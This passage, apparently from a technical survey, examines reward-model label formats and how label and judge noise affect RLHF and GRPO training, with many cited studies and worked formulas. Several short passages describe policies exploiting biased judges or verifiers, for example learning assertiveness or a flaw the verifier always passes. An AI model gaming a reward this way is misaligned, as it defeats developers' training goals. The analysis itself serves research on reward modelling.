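| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
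| Quality of product slogans | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their "errors" are disagreements between people. People made fewer errors when comparing than when scoring in every task, though the difference was small for the slogan task, which is the closest of the seven to judging a piece of writing. Differences in how strictly people score can't explain the result, because Shah and colleagues compared each person's numbers only with that person's other numbers. People don't seem to compare two things by scoring each and checking which score is higher. Comparing probably saved time partly because people gave one answer per pair instead of two.

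Fewer errors per judgement don't settle the matter, since a number carries more information than a choice. Shah and colleagues therefore also worked out how accurately the best possible method could recover the items' true values from $n$ judgements. For $d$ items, the average squared error from scores is

$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma_c$ is the noise in a score. The error from comparisons also shrinks in proportion to $d/n$, but with a different noise level and a different constant. Collecting more judgements therefore doesn't change which format is better. That depends on how much noisier scores are than comparisons, and the theory doesn't say where the dividing line is, because its upper and lower bounds for comparisons differ by a factor of at least 400,000.

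When Shah and colleagues estimated the true values from five people's answers, comparisons had about half the squared error of scores for city distances (0.168 against 0.330) and a somewhat smaller error for piano notes. For spelling mistakes, where the two formats had similar error rates, the squared error was nearly the same (0.358 for comparisons and 0.350 for scores). Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks. A practical approach is to try both formats on a few items with known answers before choosing one. A follow-up paper, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), again warns that turning scores into an order is not equivalent to asking for comparisons.

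In a more recent test for *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, fifteen experts, five for each type of painting, rated and compared 150 Chinese paintings on five aspects of quality, such as composition and brush technique. Rankings based on comparisons scored 0.795 on a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, while those based on ratings scored 0.697. The experts made about twelve times as many comparisons as ratings, which by itself would make the comparison-based rankings steadier, but these rankings still scored higher when the researchers used equal numbers of each.

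However, the comparisons didn't determine what a 3 or a 4 meant. The researchers converted them to a five-point scale with two statistical methods, and the scores differed by 0.28 points on average. When they calibrated both methods with a few paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on, the difference fell to 0.16.

### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

For language models, the closest thing to a controlled comparison is the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset. Wang and colleagues had annotators rate two responses to each prompt on the five HelpSteer2 scales, then say which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Annotators could reject both responses as invalid but couldn't declare a tie. Three to five people judged each pair.

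The raw preferences agreed only moderately, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.489. This measure is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it penalises large disagreements most. Wang and colleagues then kept only the three most similar preferences for each pair and removed the 10% of pairs on which even those three were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Finally, they removed the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, which raised kappa to 0.878 and left 7,118 pairs.

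The higher figures are not evidence that people agree this well about preferences, because keeping the three most similar answers out of five would raise agreement even if the answers were random. The last step also removes the pairs that are hardest to judge. The 0.878 measures how clean the remaining training data is, while 0.489 is closer to what a developer should expect from a new annotator.

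The same problem affects the finding, mentioned earlier, that annotators consistently preferred one of two equally rated responses in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that preferences capture finer differences than a five-point scale, which is plausible, since two responses can both deserve a 3 without being equally good. But annotators had to choose one, so some of the 45.5% may be chance. If three annotators each picked a response at random as "slightly better", all three would agree a quarter of the time. With five annotators, at least three would always agree, and the filter would keep three who did.

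Wang and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on each kind of label. RewardBench's Chat-Hard category tests whether a reward model can tell a great answer from a good one, and its Reasoning category covers mathematics and code.

| Training | RewardBench | Chat-Hard | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 84.2 | 95.8 |
| Bradley-Terry on preferences | 91.5 | 80.3 | 97.9 |
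| Scaled Bradley-Terry, which weights strong preferences more | 92.7 | 83.5 | 96.0 |
| Regression, then Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 82.9 | 95.4 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 | 85.7 | 96.7 |
| The same, with the weights extrapolated | 94.1 | 85.7 | 98.1 |

The extrapolation in the last row pushes the weights further in the direction in which the preference training had moved them.

RewardBench has 2,985 tasks, so a score near 93% has a standard error of about half a point. The ratings and the scaled preferences therefore show no clear difference in performance. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels. The results fit that conclusion, since ignoring the strength of the preferences lowered the score by 1.2 points, and adding plain Bradley-Terry training to the ratings model didn't raise its score.

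However, the preferences in this test had been filtered. A developer who trains on unfiltered preferences might get a worse model, and the study doesn't show how much worse. Each annotator also scored both responses before choosing between them in the same session, which probably made the ratings and preferences more alike than they would otherwise be. Even so, Wang and colleagues report that Bradley-Terry models trained on preferences derived from the ratings were comparatively poor in early experiments, which is consistent with the Mechanical Turk results.

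Using the strength of a preference doesn't always help. *When Less Is More* (2025) shows that reducing graded comparisons to plain ones can significantly improve estimates of the true ranking. The study covers ranking a set of items, whereas a reward model has to score new texts, but its result is still a reason to test whether the grades help before relying on them.

### The same labels, trained in different ways

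Two further studies tested the effect of discarding the pairing in preference data. Han and colleagues, who trained Meta's chatbot on heart reactions, examined whether training on single labels makes a reward model worse. They took a public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and randomly discarded one response from each pair. They labelled the remaining response 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost, and no two examples shared a prompt.

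The 3% accuracy gap mentioned earlier between a reward model trained on these single labels and a Bradley-Terry model trained on the pairs shrank as training went on and became marginal beyond 100,000 samples. With enough data, a reward model can apparently learn to separate the response's effect on a label from the prompt's.

The result is encouraging for yes/no labels, but the labels in this test were unusually good. A response got a 1 if a person had preferred it to another response to the same prompt. In effect, the threshold was the quality of the rival response, which is close to the best place for it, as in the 100-label case above. Real thumbs-up ratings depend on each user's own standards, and most users never leave one, which is closer to the 520-label case. The test shows that discarding the pairing does little harm, but it doesn't show that asking people for yes/no labels works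 as well as asking for comparisons.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) tried a similar idea on a much larger scale in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, an earlier version of the study described in the previous section. They compared the Bradley-Terry model with classifiers that treat every winner as a yes and every loser as a no. They did more than 12,000 runs, covering six language models, two datasets, six levels of label noise and up to 40,000 comparisons. To make this many runs practical, they trained small models on numerical summaries of the responses and used an existing reward model to simulate the annotators. They scored each method by how much response quality improved when it picked the best of 500 responses.

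The Bradley-Terry model was better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. As the share of wrong labels rose towards 38%, the classifiers' performance fell less. At a fixed, fairly high noise level, the classifiers were also better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. The agreement rates in the previous section imply that 16% to 25% of human labels go against the majority, which would put real preference data in the range that favours classifiers.

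Sun and colleagues placed most of the simulated mistakes on close pairs, where the Bradley-Terry model predicts them, so the result may not hold for mistakes on easy pairs. All the labels also came from comparisons, so the study supports collecting comparisons and then training a classifier on them, but not replacing comparisons with yes/no questions.

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared formats outside language modelling, in ten simulated tasks such as making a robot walk and driving on a motorway. They calculated six kinds of feedback from the known true reward:

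- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons of two short stretches of behaviour
- demonstrations by an expert
- corrections, where an expert improves on a stretch of behaviour
- descriptions, which give one score to a whole cluster of similar situations
- comparisons of two such clusters

Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons in these tasks, and the two kinds based on clusters generally did best. Noise in the ratings and comparisons reduced the learned reward's correlation with the true reward more than noise in the descriptions did. However, this correlation was a poor predictor of how well the policy would do, since in some tasks a reward with a low correlation still produced a near-expert policy.

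The main argument for comparisons is that people use rating scales differently, and the simulation doesn't test it because its simulated raters all use the scale in the same way. The results do suggest that comparisons have no large advantage when raters use the scale consistently with one another. But a simulator can describe a cluster of situations more easily than a person can, and nobody has shown that the six formats would rank in the same order for text.

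### When ratings and comparisons contradict each other

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 and separate pairwise comparisons for the same responses, then checked whether the higher-rated response was also the preferred one. They reported that the two formats disagreed about 60% of the time, both for people and for GPT-3.5, which suggests that ratings and comparisons don't measure the same thing.

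Most of these disagreements involve ties.

| Ratings and comparisons | People, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5, 42,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Among the pairs where both formats produced a winner, people picked opposite winners in the two formats about a third of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so slightly more often. It is unclear from these figures how much of this comes from the change of format and how much from ordinary noise.

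Bansal and colleagues also checked one person's comparisons against the majority of three others. They counted a tie against a winner as half right and found 62.7% agreement. If we score the table above the same way, people's ratings and comparisons agree 63% of the time, so switching formats produced about as much disagreement as switching annotators. The 60% figure mostly reflects how noisy judgements of similar responses are, and is weak evidence that the two formats measure different qualities.

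There may still be real differences between the formats. In one of the study's examples, people who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull. People who rated the responses separately marked the denser one down for being dense and not following the instructions. A response's style may stand out more beside another response, while a rater who sees it alone can compare it only with the instructions.

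Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5 and another on its comparisons, then used each to choose the best of 64 responses. When people compared the chosen responses with those of an older OpenAI model, the comparisons model's choices won 45.1% of the time and the ratings model's 39.2%, up from 33.9% without a reward model. When people rated the responses instead, the ratings model gained 5 points and the comparisons model 4.3. The researchers conclude that a reward model does better when the evaluation uses the same format as its training labels.

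The evidence for this is one-sided, because the model trained on comparisons was ahead in one evaluation and effectively tied in the other, where the gap was 0.7 points on 553 prompts. It also had more data, with 46,500 comparisons against 24,600 ratings, and the comparisons cost four times as much to collect. Still, a developer who trains on comparisons and tests only with comparisons could miss a problem that ratings would reveal.

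### Judges and irrelevant features

Comparisons draw attention to small differences, including ones that shouldn't count. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, measured this in language-model judges. They had four open-weight Llama and Qwen models judge pairs of answers, rewrote the losing answers to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions not to change the facts, and had the models judge the pairs again.

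The rewritten answer became the winner in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the two answers, and in about 9% when it scored them separately from 1 to 7. The figures were similar for all three styles and for both small and large judges. When Tripathi and colleagues also made the answers of the lowest-ranked models in a leaderboard more assertive, those models rose sharply in a ranking based on comparisons and much less in one based on scores.

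One possible explanation is that separate scores are too coarse to change. In a set of answers that all followed their formatting instructions, judges gave pairs of equally good answers the same score 85% to 93% of the time. When they compared the two answers directly, they chose a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although the prompt allowed ties. A judge that gives nearly every answer the same score is hard to mislead, but its scores are of little use for training.

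Another test by Tripathi and colleagues makes this explanation less likely. They gave the judges one answer that followed all the instructions and one that broke one, two or three of them. Judges identified the better answer well in both formats, especially when the other broke several instructions. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, the comparisons became much less accurate, while the scores hardly changed. The scores were therefore sensitive to real faults, at least to ones as clear as a missing keyword or a wrong number of paragraphs. They may not reflect subtle errors of reasoning, because the earlier results on tied scores suggest that judges often miss small differences in quality.

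The judges date from 2024 and answered without reasoning first, so current judges may do better in both formats. But a policy can still learn to be assertive in training if assertiveness wins comparisons. Shah and colleagues found that people make fewer errors when comparing, but that doesn't remove this risk, because a consistent judge can still be biased.

### Choosing a format

Yes/no labels suit tasks where a program can check the answer, because correctness is the threshold and nobody has to choose one. They also suit products whose users already leave yes/no feedback, because a hundred thousand cheap labels can make up for how little information each one carries. They are a poor choice when nearly every response would get the same label.

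Comparisons are the better choice when many people with different standards judge responses that are close in quality. They are also better when the quality being judged is hard to put on a scale, as with the paintings. If annotators can say how strong their preferences are, the developer should record this and check that it improves the reward model.

Ratings are better when a developer needs to know whether a response is good enough, not just whether it is better than another. For this reason, Wang and colleagues recommend regression models for filtering training data. Their regression model's scores usually stayed between 0 and 4, and each point on that scale had a stated meaning. The scores of their best combined model ran from −33.5 to 2.7, with no zero point shared across prompts. Scoring each response separately is also safer than comparing responses when a language-model judge is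 easily swayed by style and the faults that matter are clear-cut.

Developers can sometimes collect more than one format at once, because reading responses often takes longer than judging them. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long responses, and 455 seconds, or 9% more, when they also marked the passages they liked and disliked. Adding a rating of each response to a comparison would probably also add little time, and the ratings would show whether the preferred response was good.

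## How random noise averages out over labels and batches

Noise can enter training when a developer fits a reward model to labels that are partly wrong, and again when the policy trains on scores that vary at random. Averaging reduces the noise, over training examples when fitting the reward model and over rollouts when updating the policy. But once the reward model has learned a mistake, that mistake is no longer random, and averaging over more rollouts will not remove it.

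### Flipped preference labels

Suppose the Bradley-Terry model describes people's choices perfectly, but annotators press the wrong button on a random share $e$ of the pairs. If people prefer A to B with probability $P$, the label favours A with probability

$$P'=(1-e)P+e(1-P)=e+(1-2e)P$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$P'-\tfrac12=(1-2e)\left(P-\tfrac12\right)$$

so the flips pull every win rate towards 50%. With a true score gap of 2, A should win 88.1% of the time. If annotators flip 20% of the labels, A wins only 72.8% of the time. The reward model fits the log-odds of that share, $\ln(0.728/0.272)$, which is 0.99. The fitted gap is half the true one, but A is still ahead. The order of the two responses survives any flip rate below 50%. At 50% the labels carry no information, and above 50% they favour the worse response.

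| True gap | Win rate without flips | Win rate with 20% flips | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 57.3% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 63.9% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 72.8% | 0.99 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 78.9% | 1.32 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 79.9% | 1.38 |

Large gaps shrink more than small ones. Since one label in five is wrong, no response can win more than 80% of the time, and no fitted gap for a single pair can exceed $\ln 4$, or 1.39. The gaps fitted to separate pairs are also no longer consistent with each other. If A leads B by 2 and B leads C by 2, the labels imply gaps of 0.99 between A and B, 0.99 between B and C, and 1.32 between A and C, but with Bradley-Terry scores the last gap must equal the sum of the other two. With equally many labels on each pair, the best compromise keeps the three responses in the right order, with neighbors 0.79 apart.

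The shrinkage does no harm when a developer only picks the best of several responses. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which restores the overall scale but not the relative sizes of the gaps. The shrinkage affects a method more if it skips this division and has a KL penalty, because halving all the scores has the same effect on the objective as doubling the penalty.

A developer who knows the flip rate $e$ can correct for it by replacing $\sigma(\Delta)$ in the loss with $e+(1-2e)\sigma(\Delta)$, so that the loss is smallest at the true gap. But agreement rates aren't enough to determine $e$, because the 16% to 25% of human labels that go against the majority include ordinary disagreement over close pairs, which the Bradley-Terry model already accounts for. The true flip rate is probably well below 20% in carefully labeled datasets, so the table shows a bad case.

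The correction doesn't restore the lost information. For the measured win rate to be two standard errors away from one half, the number of labels must be

$$n=\frac{4P'(1-P')}{(1-2e)^2\left(P-\frac12\right)^2}$$

For close pairs, $P'(1-P')$ is about a quarter whatever the flip rate, so the number of labels needed grows roughly as $1/(1-2e)^2$. A flip rate of 10% multiplies it by 1.6, 20% by 2.8, 30% by 6.3 and 40% by 25. The pair in the previous section that needed 49 clean comparisons would need 142 with 20% flips. The increase is larger for easy pairs, because their clean labels are more reliable. At the same flip rate, the number for a gap of 2 rises about fivefold, from 3 to 15.

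### Why rare features stay noisy

These formulas apply to many labels on one pair. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so the averaging has to happen across pairs that share a feature. If a reward model is trained on thousands of pairs in which one response cites a source and the other doesn't, the random flips largely cancel out in what it learns about citing sources.

For a rough calculation, take 50,000 pairs with one label each. In 10,000 pairs, only one response cites a source, and in 20 pairs, only one response warns about a drug interaction. Suppose that people prefer the response with either feature 60% of the time and that the responses are otherwise equally good. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, the response with the feature is labelled as better 56% of the time.

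For citations, the measured share has a standard error of half a percentage point, so the reward model is almost certain to learn that people like them. For drug warnings, the standard error is 11 points, and the labels have about a 30% chance of showing the wrong preference overall, compared with 19% without flips. Doubling the dataset with the same mix of pairs would only reduce the 30% to about 22%. Adding twenty pairs about drug interactions would achieve the same reduction at a tiny fraction of the labeling cost.

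A real reward model doesn't learn each feature separately. It may do better on drug warnings than this calculation suggests, because it can generalise from other safety advice, but generalising can also spread errors between features. Rare features hardly affect a reward model's overall accuracy, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well the model has learned them.

### Noise in the policy update

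The second stage begins once a judge, verifier or reward model scores the policy's rollouts. Write $g$ for $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the direction that makes the sampled response more likely, and $r+\varepsilon$ for the measured reward, where $r$ is the true reward and $\varepsilon$ is noise. If the noise averages zero for every response, then

$$\mathbb{E}[(r+\varepsilon)\,g]=\mathbb{E}[r\,g]+\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\mid y]\,g\,\big]=\mathbb{E}[r\,g]$$

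The inner average $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\mid y]$ is the mean noise for a given response. It is zero, so the second term vanishes and the average update is still the true policy gradient.

It does make each estimate less precise. For $N$ independent rollouts and noise with variance $v$,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat g)=\frac1N\Big(\operatorname{Var}(r\,g)+v\,\mathbb{E}\lVert g\rVert^2\Big)$$

where $\hat g$ is the estimated gradient, and the variance of a vector means the sum of the variances of its coordinates. The first term would be there even with perfect scores, because the policy samples different responses each time. The second comes from the noise. There is no cross term, because noise that averages zero for every response is uncorrelated with anything the response determines. Both terms fall as $1/N$, so the typical error falls as $1/\sqrt N$.

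Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove a more general version for tasks with a noisy reward at each of $H$ steps. They show that the noise adds at most

$$\frac{v\,H\,W^2}{N(1-\gamma)^2}$$

to the variance. Here $\gamma$ is the discount, a factor below 1 that gives later rewards less weight, and $W^2$ is the average, over rollouts, of the largest squared length of $g$ at any step. A language model that gets one reward for a whole response corresponds to $H=1$ and $\gamma=0$, where the bound equals the noise term in the formula above.

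The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The noise averages zero for each response separately. Suppose a judge overrates lists by a point and underrates prose by a point. Its average error may be zero, but it still changes the gradient.
- The noise has a finite variance, and each rollout gets its own independent draw.
- The algorithm uses the plain policy gradient, without a group baseline, division or clipping.
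- The policy stays fixed while it generates the batch. The theorem covers one update, not a whole training run.

With a small learning rate, the policy barely changes over a few steps, so the noise also averages out over consecutive batches.

The effect of noise depends on its size relative to the variation in the true rewards. Suppose the true rewards in a group have a standard deviation of 2 and the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 1. The total variance rises from 4 to 5, so about 25% more rollouts are needed to restore the original precision. If the noise also has a standard deviation of 2, the variance doubles, and so does the number of rollouts needed.

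### What the group baseline removes

Subtracting the group's mean removes random offsets as well as fixed ones. If a judge scores a whole group in one call and happens to be strict on that call, the advantages don't change.

*Poolwise* (2026) found that differences between prompts accounted for 45% to 60% of the reward in three public reward models. Some of this share reflects answer quality, because policies answer some prompts better than others, but the baseline removes the whole share.

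The baseline is itself noisy, because it averages noisy scores, but this doesn't bias the update. According to *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026), a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged if the extra information in it is independent of the text that the policy is currently generating. The other seven rollouts in a group of eight, and the errors in their scores, satisfy this condition. Including the response's own score in the baseline only shrinks every expected update to seven eighths of its size, as described earlier. The noise in the baseline does add a little variance. Relative to the signal, the noise variance is 8/7 of what it would be with a perfect baseline, or 14% higher.

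### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

If GRPO divided every group's rewards by the same fixed number, the division would not change the effect of noise. *SocialRL* (2026) defines the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio as the squared length of the average gradient divided by the gradient's total variance. Dividing every reward by 2 divides both quantities by 4, so the ratio stays the same.

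But GRPO divides by each group's own standard deviation, which depends on the noise. The unbiasedness proof no longer applies, and two things change.

Noise makes a response's advantage vary and also shrinks its average. If the true rewards and the noise both have a standard deviation of 2, the measured rewards have a standard deviation of about 2.8. Advantages are divided by this larger number, so a response whose true reward is one standard deviation above the mean gets an average advantage of about 0.7 instead of 1.

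Second, prompts whose rollouts hardly differ get too much influence. Suppose the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 1 on two prompts, while the true rewards have a standard deviation of 2 on the first and 0.2 on the second. Without the division, the typical advantages are about 2.2 on the first prompt and 1 on the second. With it, they are 1 on both, even though 96% of the variance on the second prompt is noise.

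*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that with binary rewards, the size of an advantage depends only on how many rollouts passed and failed. If only one rollout passes, it gets the same large advantage whether it passed by luck or through a sound solution.

### How often noise reverses an advantage

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, calculate how often noise flips the sign of an advantage. They define the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) as the variance of the true rewards within a group divided by the variance of the judge's noise.

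The error in a rollout's advantage, before any division, is $\varepsilon_i-\bar\varepsilon$, its own noise minus the group's average noise. With independent noise of variance $v$ on each of $G$ rollouts, this difference has variance $v(1-1/G)$. The sign is right if the error isn't large enough to cancel the true advantage. For normally distributed noise, and a response whose true reward is $d$ standard deviations from the group mean, this gives

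$$P(\text{right sign})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d\sqrt{\text{SNR}}}{\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right)$$

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can't change a sign, so the formula also holds for GRPO. For groups of eight, the chance of a wrong sign is:

| Signal-to-noise ratio | One standard deviation from the mean | Half a standard deviation from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 14% |
| 1 | 14% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 30% | 39% |

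Averaging four independent scores for each rollout multiplies the SNR by four, which moves a judge up one row.

A developer can estimate the SNR by scoring every rollout twice. Half the average squared difference between the two scores is the noise variance. Subtracting it from the total variance of single scores within groups leaves the variance of the true rewards, which here include any bias that both scores share. For example, if single scores have a variance of 5 within groups and the noise variance is 1, the SNR is 4. In the ArenaRL experiment described earlier, the noise was about as large as the differences between rollouts, so the SNR was around 1.

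Even a 30% chance that an advantage has the wrong sign doesn't prevent learning. Wrong signs mostly affect responses near the group's average, which would have had small advantages anyway. Averaged over many rollouts, better responses still get higher advantages. With a low SNR, the policy needs more rollouts to make the same progress.

### Wrong verdicts and Youden's index

A binary verdict can't have noise that averages zero for every response. When the verifier makes a mistake on a good response, the reward can only fall from 1 to 0, and on a bad response it can only rise from 0 to 1. The effect on the gradient is still simple if the errors are random. Let $f_+$ be the false positive rate and $f_-$ the false negative rate. A good response passes with probability $1-f_-$ and a bad one with probability $f_+$, and the difference is Youden's index:

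$$J=1-f_+-f_-$$

If $r$ is 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one, the average measured reward is $f_++J\,r$. The constant $f_+$ drops out of the gradient for the same reason a baseline does, so the expected gradient is exactly $J$ times the true one. Flipping a share $e$ of all verdicts gives $J=1-2e$, the same factor that shrinks the win rates in preference data.

The average update is $J$ times as large, while the random scatter of the rewards stays roughly the same when good and bad responses are about equally common. Restoring the original signal-to-noise ratio therefore takes about $1/J^2$ times as many rollouts. That is 2.8 times as many for $J=0.6$ and 25 times as many for $J=0.2$. The checkers whose error rates appeared in the section on binary rewards would need the following, if their errors were random:

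| Checker | $J$ | Rollouts needed, compared with a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, on MATH-500 | 0.90 | 1.2 times |
| Reward model AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 2.9 times |
| Language model, on MATH-500 | 0.50 | 4.0 times |

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use $J$ to predict the course of a whole training run with GRPO. In their simplest model, the policy gives a bad response to a prompt with probability $b$ and a good one otherwise. The verifier passes a share $q=f_++J(1-b)$ of the responses, so the standard deviation of the rewards is $s(b)=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. The average advantage of a good response exceeds that of a bad one by

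$$\frac{J}{s(b)}$$

The resulting learning equation is

$$\frac{db}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{s(b)}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

where $t$ is training time and $\eta$ the learning rate. One factor of $b(1-b)$ comes from the update, which needs both good and bad rollouts to compare. The other comes from converting a change in log-odds into a change in probability, which is small near 0 and 1.

The sign of $J$ determines the outcome. If $J$ is positive, $b$ falls towards zero and the policy learns to answer correctly. If $J$ is zero, there is no systematic change, although the luck of sampling still moves the policy about. If $J$ is negative, bad responses get more reward than good ones, and $b$ rises towards 1. Rad and colleagues sum this up as "rate, not fate", because any verifier with a positive $J$ eventually leads to the same accuracy in the model and errors affect only the speed. (The section on added random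 errors covers their experiments.)

The prediction assumes that the verifier makes each kind of error at the same rate on every response. If it always passes one kind of bad response, the policy can learn to produce that kind even if the overall $J$ is positive. The equation also requires $b$ to start below 1, because a policy that never produces a good response doesn't learn even from a perfect verifier.

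Rad and colleagues say that with $J=0.5$, training takes roughly twice as many steps. This $1/J$ rule differs from the $1/J^2$ rule for rollouts because their equation describes the average update and ignores the scatter from finite groups. The $1/J$ rule fits very large batches, where the scatter hardly matters. With small batches, noisy rewards reduce the policy's progress per step and make the scatter larger relative to that progress.

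Even for large batches, the $1/J$ rule is only a rough guide, because $s(b)$ also depends on the errors. The table below shows the speed of learning with three verifiers, all with $J=0.6$, relative to a perfect verifier, as calculated from the learning equation.

| Error rates | Half of responses bad | 10% bad | 1% bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% false positives | 65% | 76% | 77% |
| 20% of each | 60% | 41% | 15% |
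| 40% false negatives | 65% | 36% | 12% |

False negatives slow down the last stage of training far more than $J$ suggests. When nearly every response is good and the verifier is perfect, the rewards hardly vary, so dividing by their standard deviation gives the rare failure a very large negative advantage. Random rejections of good responses keep the standard deviation high, so the rare bad response no longer gets such a large negative advantage. Rad and colleagues show that, in the long run, $b$ falls as $1/t^2$ when there are no false negatives, but only as $1/t$ when there are some. Reaching a very low error rate could therefore take many times longer, not just twice as long. False positives look harmless in this table only because the model assumes they are random.

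### More rollouts or repeated judge calls

A developer with a noisy judge can spend the budget on more rollouts or on scoring each rollout several times. Let each rollout get $m$ independent judge calls, and let $v_r$ be the variance of the true rewards and $v$ the noise variance of one call. Leaving out factors that stay the same, the variance of the estimated gradient is about

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(v_r+\frac{v}{m}\right)$$

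If a rollout costs $C$ and a call costs $c$, a budget $B$ buys $N=B/(C+mc)$ rollouts. Substituting this and minimising over $m$ gives

$$m^*=\sqrt{\frac{C\,v}{c\,v_r}}$$

With equal variances and rollouts that cost ten times as much as calls, $m^*=\sqrt{10}$, or about three calls per rollout.

| Calls per rollout | Rollouts for the price of 12,000 calls | Variance, compared with three calls |
|---|---|---|
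| 1 | 1,091 | 27% higher |
| 2 | 1,000 | 4% higher |
| 3 | 923 | – |
| 4 | 857 | 1% higher |
| 10 | 600 | 27% higher |

Two to four judge calls per rollout work nearly as well as the best number, so a developer doesn't need precise estimates of the variances. If a call takes as much compute as a rollout, as it may when the judge reasons at length, one call per rollout is best.

Timor and colleagues study how a developer should choose between cheap noisy scores and expensive accurate ones when a fixed budget covers only scoring. The added variance is then proportional to the cost of a score times its noise variance, so the best choice minimises that product. The most accurate scores available are best if doubling the price cuts the noise variance by more than half, and cheap scores on more rollouts are best if it cuts the variance by less than half. Averaging independent calls falls exactly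 on the borderline, because doubling the number of calls halves the variance. In the example above, averaging helps only because each extra rollout also costs money.

Repeated calls to a judge help only if their errors are independent. Zheng and colleagues had three judges score 60 group travel plans from 1 to 10, along with 55 rewritten versions of each plan that changed the order, wording or layout but not the content. At temperature zero, Gemini 3 Flash gave an unchanged plan the same score every time, so averaging repeated calls would not have changed the result. Across the rewritten versions, however, the variance of its scores reached 1.7 for some types of plan, a standard deviation of 1.3 points. In one case, discussing the travellers in a different order raised the score from 3.5 to 5.5. Averaging scores over several rewritten versions of each plan would reduce this noise.

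Another option is to average several checks within one rollout. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the policy solves three mathematics problems in one response, and the accuracy reward is the fraction it gets right. If the three outcomes are independent, given the policy's chance of solving each problem, the variance due to luck is at most 1/12, compared with 1/4 for a single problem. The variance falls by less if the outcomes are positively correlated, which can happen here because the three solutions share a limit of 8,000 tokens, so a long first solution leaves less room for the others.

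### Noise from the choice of reference answer

Some noise comes from how developers build the training examples, even when every label is accurate. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, studied models that recommend films in response to Reddit requests. A request gets replies from 5.3 people on average, and 88% of the suggested titles each appear in only one person's reply. An earlier method, Rank-GRPO, turns each reply into a separate training example and rewards the policy's list of films only for titles in that reply, so a good list can score well or badly depending on whose reply the example uses.

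With a 2-billion-parameter model, the choice of reply accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages. On similar datasets for books and music, it accounted for 66% and 79%. On the film dataset, all the lists got the same score in 55% of the comparisons, so the policy learned nothing from those comparisons. Counting the titles from all the replies reduced that share to 12%.

Li and colleagues show that averaging the reward over the replies leaves the expected update unchanged and lowers its variance, as long as the algorithm doesn't divide by each group's standard deviation. With that division, averaging can give a rare reply too much weight. Suppose 40 people replied, one of them named a certain film, and only one of the policy's lists includes it. That list's averaged reward is only 1/40, but the division gives it the same advantage as if all 40 people had named the film.

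Their method, ReMaRk, avoids this by giving a full reward for any title that at least one person named. It also samples each request equally often, whereas Rank-GRPO samples a request once for every reply. In ten combinations of model and dataset, ReMaRk needed 25% to 53% as many steps to match the accuracy that Rank-GRPO reached in 2,000. When training on the film data continued until both methods stopped improving, the difference between them was no longer significant for the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models, but ReMaRk stayed 0.8 points ahead for the 4-billion-parameter model. These results mostly fit the theory that random noise slows learning without changing its final result.

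ReMaRk doesn't test noise reduction alone, because it also changes the goal by counting a film that one person named as much as one that everyone named. A cleaner test kept Rank-GRPO's formula and averaged its advantages over all the replies. This raised the share of people's suggestions that appeared in the model's top 20 by 0.93 percentage points.

Doubling the number of lists per request from 8 to 16 did not help Rank-GRPO. The $1/N$ in the variance formula applies only to independent draws of the noise, but Rank-GRPO scores all the lists in a group against the same reply, so sixteen lists still contain only one draw. The group baseline can't remove this noise either, because a different reply would change which lists score above the average.

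## Experiments that add random errors to the reward

The theory in the previous section predicts that random errors slow learning without changing its final result, as long as $J$ is positive. To test this, researchers take a reliable checker, such as a set of unit tests, and corrupt its verdicts at a known rate during training. They then grade the trained policy with the uncorrupted checker. The measured drop in score ranges from almost nothing to more than 30 percentage points.

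### Code generation

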